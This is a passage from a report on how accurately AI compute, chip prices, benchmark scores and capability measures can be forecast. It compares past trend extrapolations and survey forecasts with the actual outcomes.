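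In the invented backtest used earlier to compare four horizons, the average error of the past year's trend doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 between horizons of 12 and about 22 months, and from 1.45 to 2.9 between about 22 and 36 months. The doubling time lengthened from about 10 months to 14, so the errors were not growing exponentially. A real AI series has so few separate test periods that only a large change in the doubling time would be convincing.

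For lead times too long to backtest, researchers can vary the inputs of an explicit model, which is called sensitivity analysis. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a suitable model, in which the METR time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also use compute. As a result, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

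With the older doubling time of seven months, the model's METR time horizon would grow about 35-fold in three years. If compute grew half as fast throughout, the horizon would grow only about sixfold. A 20% error in the assumed growth rate of compute would put the three-year forecast off by about one doubling, as would a starting value that was wrong by a factor of two. Over six years, the error from compute growth would be two doublings, while the error from the starting value would still be one. Learning about companies' plans for compute would therefore be more useful for long-range forecasts than measuring today's models more precisely.

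Inputs should be varied together as well as one at a time. Petchey and colleagues varied the uncertainty in both the growth rate and the starting size of their simulated population, and the effects on the forecast horizon interacted. Testing each input alone would have missed that interaction.

Sensitivity analysis also can't show the effect of anything the model leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* explicitly rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research without needing more compute. Varying the model's inputs, however widely, would never produce the runaway growth in the last column of the table. Testing that possibility requires running a second model that includes this feedback, over a wide range of feedback strengths.

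## How far ahead compute and prices can be predicted

Chips and data centers take a long time to build, so forecasters of compute and prices can already see part of next year's supply, an advantage they lack with most other AI indicators. This helps them for a year or two. Beyond that, compute forecasts mostly extend past trends, and the best-known one was badly wrong.

### The 2018 extrapolation

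In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated how much compute was used to train well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training run grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months, compared with about two years between 1959 and 2012.

OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long. It did not make a five-year forecast, but the table shows what the trend line implied, next to the rates Epoch AI measured later.

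| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 205,000× |
| Epoch AI, language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 3,100× |
| Epoch AI, AI models since 2010 | 5.6 months | 1,600× |

Over five years, the 2018 rate gives a growth figure that is too high by a factor of about 65 to 125. Growth at that rate is so fast that even rounding changes the figure substantially. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the doubling time as 3.5 months, which lowers the five-year figure to 145,000-fold, and OpenAI's other description of the trend, roughly tenfold a year, lowers it to 100,000-fold.

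Starting the projection from AlphaGo Zero made the error worse. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, some 22 times as many as a large translation system from the year before. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from there, the largest run would have reached 3 × 10²⁸ operations by October 2022. Grok 4, still the largest run Epoch AI lists, came out almost three years later and used about a sixtieth as much. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew only 2.8-fold a year.

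Simple arithmetic about spending would have raised doubts at the time. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. If the figure was $5 million and chips gave about 1.5 times more performance per dollar each year, spending would have had to grow almost eightfold a year, reaching $140 billion for a single run after five years. OpenAI said that absolute limits were far away, but after six years a single run would have exceeded $1 trillion, its estimate of the whole world's annual hardware budget.

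OpenAI's worked examples also allow a rough estimate of volatility. From 2012 to 2017, the largest run among them for each year grew 1.1-fold, 16-fold, 3-fold, 260-fold and 22-fold. The average is about 12-fold a year, and the volatility *K* is 2.1 in natural logarithms. By the random-walk error formula, a forecast has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 3 for about six weeks. At five years, the forecast's 80% range extends a factor of 26,000 in each direction. The actual miss was therefore an ordinary error for a series this erratic, and the data never supported a five-year forecast.

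These values are crude. The one for the translation system includes a guessed correction of about 30-fold, although replacing that system with the next-largest run from 2016 only lowers *K* to 1.9. OpenAI aimed to estimate each value to within a factor of 2 to 3, so measurement error alone could be as large as the forecast's whole tolerance.

### Training compute one to three years ahead

The trend since 2020 has been slower and much steadier, at fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of fourfold to sixfold. But there are good reasons to expect it to slow down.

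Training runs cannot keep getting longer, so training compute may grow more slowly than it has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used in actual runs grew 4.8-fold a year. To remove the effect of longer runs, it also calculates how much compute each run's hardware would have delivered in exactly one year. That figure grew 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.3 to 4.3. Over three years, the two rates give 111-fold and 33-fold growth. If run lengths hit their limit now, this change alone would make the trend forecast more than 3 times too high by the third year.

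The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If both trends continued for three years, the compute used in the largest training run would grow 125-fold and the computing power of chips sold would grow 16-fold, so the run would need eight times its current share of new chips. Leading developers can increase their share for a while because, as Epoch AI notes, they still use only part of the world's AI compute. But they could hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production.

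Forecasts of chip supply can depend heavily on the starting year used to estimate growth. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's work, reported growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). By October the headline rate was 2.5-fold, below that interval. The main reason is probably that the newer estimate leaves out the surge of 2023. Over three years, forecasts based on the two rates differ by a factor of 2.3, which is most of the error that a factor-of-3 tolerance allows.

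Recent quarters do not settle which rate to use. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Product schedules and orders help forecasters here because a trend line fitted to sales through July leaves out Rubin, which everyone in the industry knew was coming.

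Data centers under construction provide firmer evidence. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 holds the current record, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Extending the trend gives about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, the largest site it names for that date, to have 3.7 million. Since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, any site that will surpass Hyperion by then should already be under construction. A forecaster who knows of no such site should choose a figure closer to 3.7 million than to 6 million.

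These capacities also limit the size of training runs. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a run achieves a third of that, Colossus 2 could carry out about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nearly nine times the estimate for Grok 4, and Hyperion about 10²⁸. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would require a run of nearly 3 × 10²⁸ operations by January 2028, which would occupy all of Hyperion for almost nine months. A company could do this, or spread the run over several sites, but the trend already looks hard to sustain little more than a year ahead.

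Most of the sites relevant to a forecast three years ahead are still plans, so the forecast depends on who will pay for them. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI says capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which would grow to nearly $5 trillion after three years at that rate. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five of the largest spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would be investing more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They can borrow, but the forecast then depends on how much lenders will provide as well as on engineering.

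Capacity doesn't determine how much compute a developer will use for one model, either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November 2026 because of concerns about AI improving itself. With the run only weeks away, Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that it would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, down from an earlier expectation of 6 × 10²⁷. Part of the drop comes from counting operations in a different number format, so it is hard to say how much of the change was real.

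### Errors in the compute estimates

Nesov was reacting to a disclosure that affects the whole series. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Faisal, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so the gap isn't due to Anthropic counting only pretraining.

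Willison (2025) quotes an earlier correction, which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, added to an article after hearing from Anthropic. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Two corrections from one company don't establish that estimates for other developers are wrong, but both were in the same direction, and nobody outside the companies can check most of the other values.

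Such errors distort a forecast most when the older values are right and the recent ones are inflated. Suppose the latest values in a six-year record are four times too high. If measured growth is fivefold a year, true growth would be fourfold, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. A three-year forecast would be eight times too high, with a factor of four coming from the starting value and a factor of two from the growth rate. The error in the starting value alone would exceed a user's factor-of-3 tolerance on the day the forecast was made.

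Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold have the same weakness. Epoch AI projected between tens and hundreds of models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, depending on the scenario. If outsiders have mistakenly placed some models above that threshold, the projection starts from too high a count. Kaplan's disclosure covers most Claude models, not all, so a few could still have been very large runs, which are the ones that matter for forecasting the largest run in the world.

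### Chip prices and the memory shortage

Chip performance per dollar improves much more slowly than training compute grows, and most of the figures behind it are easier to check. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300. In constant dollars, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an improvement of 49% a year over nine years, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for average spending since 2023. The match is partly luck, because the first figure compares the launch prices of two chips and the second averages everything customers bought.

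Average performance per dollar can change without any new technology. Most spending goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin, while some custom chips, such as Google's TPU v6e, offer more performance per dollar. If buyers moved to these chips, the average would jump, and a trend fitted to earlier data would not predict it.

Even so, slow growth limits how wrong a forecast can be. At 49% a year, performance per dollar takes 2.75 years to triple, so a forecast of no improvement would stay within a factor of 3 for that long if the trend continued. A forecast that extended the trend would also stay within that factor over the same period if progress stopped or ran at twice its usual speed on a logarithmic scale.

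Epoch AI doesn't describe the series in enough detail to estimate its yearly volatility, but Farmer and Lafond's link between speed and volatility suggests a *K* of about 0.32. With that value, the forecast horizon for a factor-of-3 tolerance is about four years with the nine-year record and about two years with only the data since 2023.

In 2026, memory showed how a falling cost can reverse. Memory had become cheaper for decades, with interruptions, but demand from AI data centers has now made it scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity. An AI chip needs a lot of memory too. If memory made up a third of a chip's cost and doubled in price, the chip would cost a third more, and a year's 49% gain in performance per dollar would shrink to 12%. (Those proportions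 are invented.)

A bad year like this is consistent with the long-run trend. In a random walk with average improvement of 49% and a *K* of 0.32, performance per dollar would fall in about one year in nine. The shortage also shows that errors in different forecasts can have a common cause. Building data centers faster raises demand for memory, which makes it more expensive to build more of them. A planner who combines a high forecast for compute with the usual decline in hardware prices may be assuming two things unlikely to happen together.

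### The price of a fixed level of quality

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster than the price of chips, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* estimates a five- to tenfold fall a year, while Epoch AI's analysis of six tests found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

A forecast based on the middle of the first range, about sevenfold a year, would stay within a factor of 3 of either end for about three years. A forecast based on the middle of the second range, 90-fold a year, would be off by a factor of 3 at either end in less than six months. The true horizons must be shorter, because these estimates assume that each rate stays constant and leave out new shocks. A price forecast for a particular task should start with how fast that task has been getting cheaper, because an average over other tasks is a poor guide to it.

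Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. If they contribute about 1.5-fold a year, a total fall of 5- to 10-fold leaves another 3- to 7-fold for everything else, including smaller models that perform as well as older large ones, better software and lower profit margins. *Data Insights* reports that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could handle grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. Forecasting this price therefore mostly means forecasting software progress, which, unlike data center growth, can't be tracked by watching construction sites.

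The records are also short because a level of performance has no price until some model reaches it. The first model to do so tends to be expensive, so the series starts at a high point, and the steepest decline may come early. In that case, applying the first year's rate to the next three years would exaggerate the fall.

### Wright's law

All of these forecasts treat time as the driver of progress. A rival approach dates from a 1936 study of airplane production by Theodore Wright. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line:

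log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production,

where ω is negative. With ω at −0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by 20%.

Lafond and colleagues backtested Wright's law and the simple time trend on their 51 products and technologies, and the two methods performed about equally well. A similar result is expected when cumulative production grows at a constant rate *r*, because cost then changes by ω*r* every year. This is a steady time trend, so the two methods have the same expected error.

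Forecasts from Wright's law and from a time trend differ only when production is erratic. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law then has an advantage, because large swings in production make it easier to estimate ω. They found few such swings in their data, where cumulative production mostly followed a smooth exponential. An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law far better than a time trend, but neither Lafond and colleagues' results nor the earlier results of Nagy and colleagues support this.

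The backtest also favored Wright's law by treating future production as known. A real forecaster has to predict production first, and any error carries over into the cost forecast. For AI chips, predicting production means choosing between growth rates such as 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year.

An error in forecasting chip production, though, produces a smaller error in forecasting cost. As a rough illustration, if cumulative chip production grows 2.5-fold a year while cost per unit of performance falls by the usual factor of 1.49 a year, each doubling of production lowers cost by about 26%. If production grew 3.3-fold a year instead, cost would fall by a factor of 1.68 a year. After three years, the two production forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.3, but the two cost forecasts would differ by a factor of only 1.4. The example is somewhat circular, because production measured in computing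 power rises partly because each chip gets better.

It is also doubtful that production drives costs down. The causation may run the other way, with lower prices increasing demand and therefore production. Lafond and colleagues cite research on technologies that improved exponentially even when cumulative production did not grow exponentially. They recommend the time trend when nothing unusual will happen to production. For policy questions, such as how a large subsidy would affect costs, they recommend Wright's law, provided that cumulative production does lower costs. Under that condition, Wright's law would be useful for estimating how a collapse in investment might affect AI chip prices, whereas a time trend would predict no effect.

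### The most predictable series

The table shows how far ahead each indicator can be predicted to within a factor of 3 with 80% probability. Only the first row uses values for each year. The calculation for new chip capacity assumes identical growth in all three years from 2024 to 2026, which hides real fluctuations and makes the horizon too long. The other two rows take their volatility from Farmer and Lafond's cost data.

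| Series | Average yearly growth | Volatility *K* | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, 2012 to 2017 | 12× | 2.1 | 6 weeks |
| Training compute since 2020 | 5× | 0.7 to 1.2, borrowed | 4 to 11 months |
| New chip capacity since 2023 | 3.1× | at least 0.44 | at most 20 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 0.32, borrowed | 2 to 4 years |

Chip performance per dollar is the most predictable of these series, mainly because it changes slowly. It improves in spurts, so regularity contributes little to its predictability. The horizon for training compute since 2020 may be too short, since Epoch AI's two estimates of its growth, 4.8-fold and fivefold, are close together. But recent compute estimates are in doubt, which suggests the horizon may be too long, and that doubt would remain even if growth were perfectly steady.

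Chip prices are easier to predict than training compute, but the date when they will cross a threshold is no easier to predict. One year ahead, the formula gives an 80% error of about 1.2 years either way for chip performance per dollar, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 years for training compute.

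## How far ahead benchmark scores can be predicted

Unlike compute, which can keep growing for years, a benchmark score can only range from 0% to 100%. These limits keep any forecast from missing by more than 100 points, but they make long forecasts harder. A score can stay near zero for years, cross the middle of its range in months, and then level off near the top, where it no longer measures progress.

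### One error, many sizes

Forecasters usually model a score's S-shaped curve as a sigmoid. To turn the curve into a straight line, they convert the score *p*, written as a fraction, into its logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and a score of 95% has one of about 2.9. The logit scale has no upper or lower limit, so a forecaster can extend a trend on it as easily as a trend in training compute. Converting the result back to a percentage is the difficult part, because the same error in logits can correspond to very different errors in percentage points.

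| Forecast score | Result one logit lower | Result one logit higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% |
| 95% | 87% | 98% |

An error of one logit shifts a score of 50% by 23 points in either direction, and a score of 95% by about 3 points upwards or 8 downwards.

Near the bottom of the curve, models can improve a great deal while their scores barely change. On a test of 300 problems, scores of 1% and 3% are only six problems apart, which could easily be luck, but they differ by more than one logit. A forecast that starts from the wrong one of these scores will be off by more than 20 percentage points when the trend reaches the middle of the curve. On four-option multiple-choice tests, the curve bottoms out at about 25%, the score from guessing.

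The highest achievable score is uncertain too, because some benchmark questions are faulty. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, have errors. It also found that 87% of the 500 had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. A forecast of 95% might therefore be impossible to meet, however much AI improves.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

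A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are close to the highest achievable and too similar to rank. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the statistical error of that gap. They found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks compiled by experts lasted longer before becoming saturated.

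The count of 29 is approximate. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how their formula adjusts for test size, about four-fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation bands, although their ranking changed little.

The logit scale gives a rough idea of how long a benchmark lasts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record was 6.9% in August 2021. It was 94.8% at the start of 2025, according to Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is a gain of 5.5 logits in 3.4 years, or about 1.6 a year. At that pace, a benchmark takes 3.7 years to go from 5% to 95%, and less than two years to go from 50% to 95%.

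Scores on some benchmarks have risen faster. When FrontierMath came out in late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems. By the end of 2025 the record was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, a gain of about 3.5 logits in little more than a year.

A benchmark's useful life limits how far ahead its scores can be usefully forecast. Once the benchmark is saturated, a forecast of "about 97%" has no skill, because a forecast of "no change" would do just as well, and it gives no information about what models will be able to do. Under a fixed tolerance, the horizon would still be endless, since the forecast may stay within a few points of the true score indefinitely. Researchers usually move on to a harder version of the test, whose scores form a new series.

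### Backtests on compute and release dates

Benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, so one way to forecast them is to fit an S-curve to the scores of existing models and extend it to larger ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises David Owen's test of this method. Owen fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of larger ones. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. For individual tasks, Owen's full paper (2024) gives an average error of 18 points.

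The average score over many tasks is easier to predict because scores on individual tasks often jump at different model sizes, and averaging smooths out the jumps. Prediction errors were below 10 points for more than half of the individual tasks, but much larger for a few.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. An error of 6 points that far ahead would be excellent, but Owen's test used the actual compute of the larger models, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Predicting far ahead is also hard when the only data come from low-scoring models and scores then rise steeply, as Epoch AI notes.

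An earlier forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), reported a more pessimistic result. A task's improvement from one model size to the next had almost no correlation with its improvement at the following step. Readers objected that many of the tasks were small and that the weaker models were close to guessing. The post's author replied that pure noise should produce a negative correlation, because a lucky score tends to be followed by a smaller gain. Epoch AI's explanation is that studies with only a few models can miss a pattern that shows up in a longer series. Both results suggest that forecasters should avoid predicting performance on a single narrow task from its last improvement.

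In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the link between compute and benchmark scores is stable over time. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of openly available models exceed at each level of compute, by fitting an S-curve to models from one period. They then tested the curve on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more new models than expected scored above the curve, because models were getting better at mathematics without using more compute.

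Averaged over the six benchmarks, the S-curve's error was only about a fifth lower than that of a baseline that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also tested only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so their results are evidence about predicting the next quarter's models at similar levels of compute, not at much higher ones.

Forecasters often don't know how much compute a leading model used, so release dates are a practical alternative. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods using data on 38 models. Two predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either a summary of the model's scores on several benchmarks or its Elo rating from users' votes, and then used an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

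Typical errors ranged from 0.082 to 0.197, or about 8 to 20 points. The best method used the release date and the summary of benchmark scores, and the worst used compute and the Elo rating. Some test periods lasted only two months, so even the best result is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

General ability also has limited power to predict a particular score. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used the SWE-bench Verified scores of 34 models to predict their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The 95% interval was ±16.2 percentage points, even though the formula did not have to forecast future scores. For a model with 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, it predicts a GPQA score of 88%, with an interval from 72% to 104%. The upper end exceeds the maximum score of 100% because the formula is linear in percentage points, and using a logit scale would prevent this.

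### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the record scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

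The other four benchmarks were RE-Bench (seven machine-learning research problems), Cybench (40 tasks from security competitions), OSWorld (a test of operating a computer) and FrontierMath. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an expert's reference solution, and the maximum is near 2. The table uses Epoch AI's published results, and its skill column compares the median forecast with a forecast of no change.

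| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill over no change | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 0.55 too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 1.03 too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 0.57 too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.03 too low |

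These are good forecasts for a lead time of about a year. The misses on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were almost the same size on the logit scale. The OSWorld miss was nearly twice as large in percentage points (13 against 7), mainly because the SWE-bench score was closer to the ceiling.

Pimpale and colleagues had forecast three of the same scores for January 2026. With the best publicly known tools and prompts, they expected 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, very close to the survey's medians. Their formula and the survey respondents were wrong in the same direction on each benchmark, too high on one and too low on the other. Agreement between a statistical method and a group of people gives little reassurance if both rely on the same past trend.

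Pimpale and colleagues' RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was much too low. As they had noted, it was based on results for which METR had made little effort to improve the models' performance. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which was too wide to help most planners. The record passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year early.

The effort put into tools and prompts can affect a benchmark score more than a year of progress does. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best setups, a gap of 33 points. The record for single attempts rose by about 19 points during 2025, from 62% to 80.9%. A benchmark forecast is therefore of little use unless it specifies the setup.

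### An easy baseline and a moving start

The survey's skill scores depend heavily on the starting scores. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast of no change from that score would have missed the result by 9.2 points, while the median forecast missed by 7.1. Using o3's score as the starting point therefore lowers the skill score from 0.73 to 0.23.

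Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's score, because it was the best of five attempts and the survey asked about single attempts. But the record for single attempts had also risen, from 55% to 62%, in December 2024, and using that record would give a skill of 0.62. The same forecast can have a skill of 0.73, 0.62 or 0.23, depending on which record is used. On Cybench, the organisers gave respondents a record of 35%, unaware that another model had already reached 45%. Using the true record lowers the skill from 0.57 to 0.46.

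"No change" is also an easy baseline to beat here, as it is for any fast-growing series. A harder baseline is to assume that every benchmark gains 1.6 logits a year, the average pace on MATH up to the time of the survey. From the survey's starting scores, this rule predicts 86% on SWE-bench Verified, 73% on Cybench, 62% on OSWorld and 9% on FrontierMath. It comes closer than the median forecast on the first three but misses FrontierMath by 32 points. Anyone who proposes such a rule now already knows the results, so its accuracy on the first three is only weak evidence that respondents added nothing to a crude trend on those benchmarks.

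Over a few months, a forecast of no change can be hard to beat. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. The actual best score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5, giving it a skill of −3.2.

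The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The record was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 scored 24% while it was still open. Epoch AI says the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3's announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was close because the two groups' errors offset each other. The skill of the forecasts, measured against the record each group knew about, was roughly 0.2 before the announcement and 0.4 after it.

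The respondents' stated uncertainty was more reasonable. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result. These percentages come from only five outcomes, though, so the same people could have looked badly overconfident in a different year.

### Revenue and the 2026 survey

The survey's largest miss on a growing quantity was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about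 4.8-fold.

The revenue and Cybench forecasts were too low by similar amounts of time, although a miss of almost half looks much worse than one of 20 points. Revenue growing 4.8-fold a year rises from the forecast $16 billion to the actual $30.4 billion in about five months. The Cybench score, at its 2025 pace, took about six months to rise from the forecast value to the actual one.

Respondents also predicted what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected it to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate.

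AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on January 25 (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The forecasts cover the whole year, so the results will come only after December. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster has already checked ten separate predictions for the year. By August, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal appeared to have failed, although the case turned out to be ambiguous.

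### Forecasts that start near zero

Forecasts made in 2021 were much less accurate. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created MATH, commissioned predictions from forecasters on the platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected the highest MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 30, 2022. It rose to 50.3%, so they were off by 38 points, or 1.9 logits. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on another task, recognising images that someone had altered to fool the model.

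More careful forecasters did not foresee the jump either. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

The result of testing forecasts on a single date can also depend heavily on the date. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model, and appeared on the day the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so if the forecasts had been for one day earlier, a prediction of no change would have beaten the forecasters.

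The forecasters expected a record of just over 50% in June 2025, but it had already passed 94% by January that year. They were about 44 points too low, a larger error than in 2022. Their skill relative to a forecast of no change still rose from 0.13 for 2022 to about 0.5 for 2025, because the no-change forecast had worsened even more than theirs.

Forecasts improved once the MATH score was no longer near zero. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the June 2023 result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the personal forecast Steinhardt made in July 2022. Metaculus forecasters did about equally well. Hypermind's range for MATH included the result, but its range for MMLU missed by a wide margin.

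FrontierMath fits the same pattern. Forecasters who saw a record of only 2% missed by about 30 points, while the median forecasts missed by 7 to 20 points on the three benchmarks that started between 24% and 55%. Two mathematics tests are a small sample, but errors should be larger when scores start near zero, because such scores don't show how close models are to solving the problems.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested forecasts with longer lead times. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to results at least as good as the actual ones.

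| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (a reading test) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat either a forecast of "no change" or an extension of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving subjects such as energy, so the result doesn't show that the trend would have been the better forecast on AI benchmarks alone. Still, any panel of experts should have to beat the trend as a baseline.

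### The horizon at different scores

The one-year forecasts give a rough idea of how far ahead benchmark scores can be predicted. The median forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath in 2025 and for MATH in 2022 missed by an average of 0.8 logits. A user who can accept an average error of 10 percentage points can accept about 0.4 logits when scores are near 50%. Forecasts would stay within that limit for about six months if errors grow in proportion to lead time, or about three months if they grow with its square root, as in a random walk.

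When the forecast is around 95%, a result 10 points lower is 1.2 logits away, which extends the horizon to between one and a half and two years. But a benchmark at that level is nearly saturated, so the extra accuracy is of little use. Near the floor, an average miss of 0.8 logits is probably too low an estimate, since the worst of the five misses started there.

Forecasts of benchmark scores in 2030 extend far beyond these horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists disagreed widely about the best score that year on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. At MATH's average pace, scores would rise from 10% to 60% in about a year and a half, so much of this disagreement could come from different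 guesses about when scores will start rising quickly.

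## How far ahead the METR time horizon and capability indices can be predicted

Unlike single benchmarks, the METR time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no maximum value, so forecasting them three years ahead is at least possible. But both are estimated from a limited set of tests, and the most recent values, from which every forecast starts, are usually the least certain.

### From task results to a trend line

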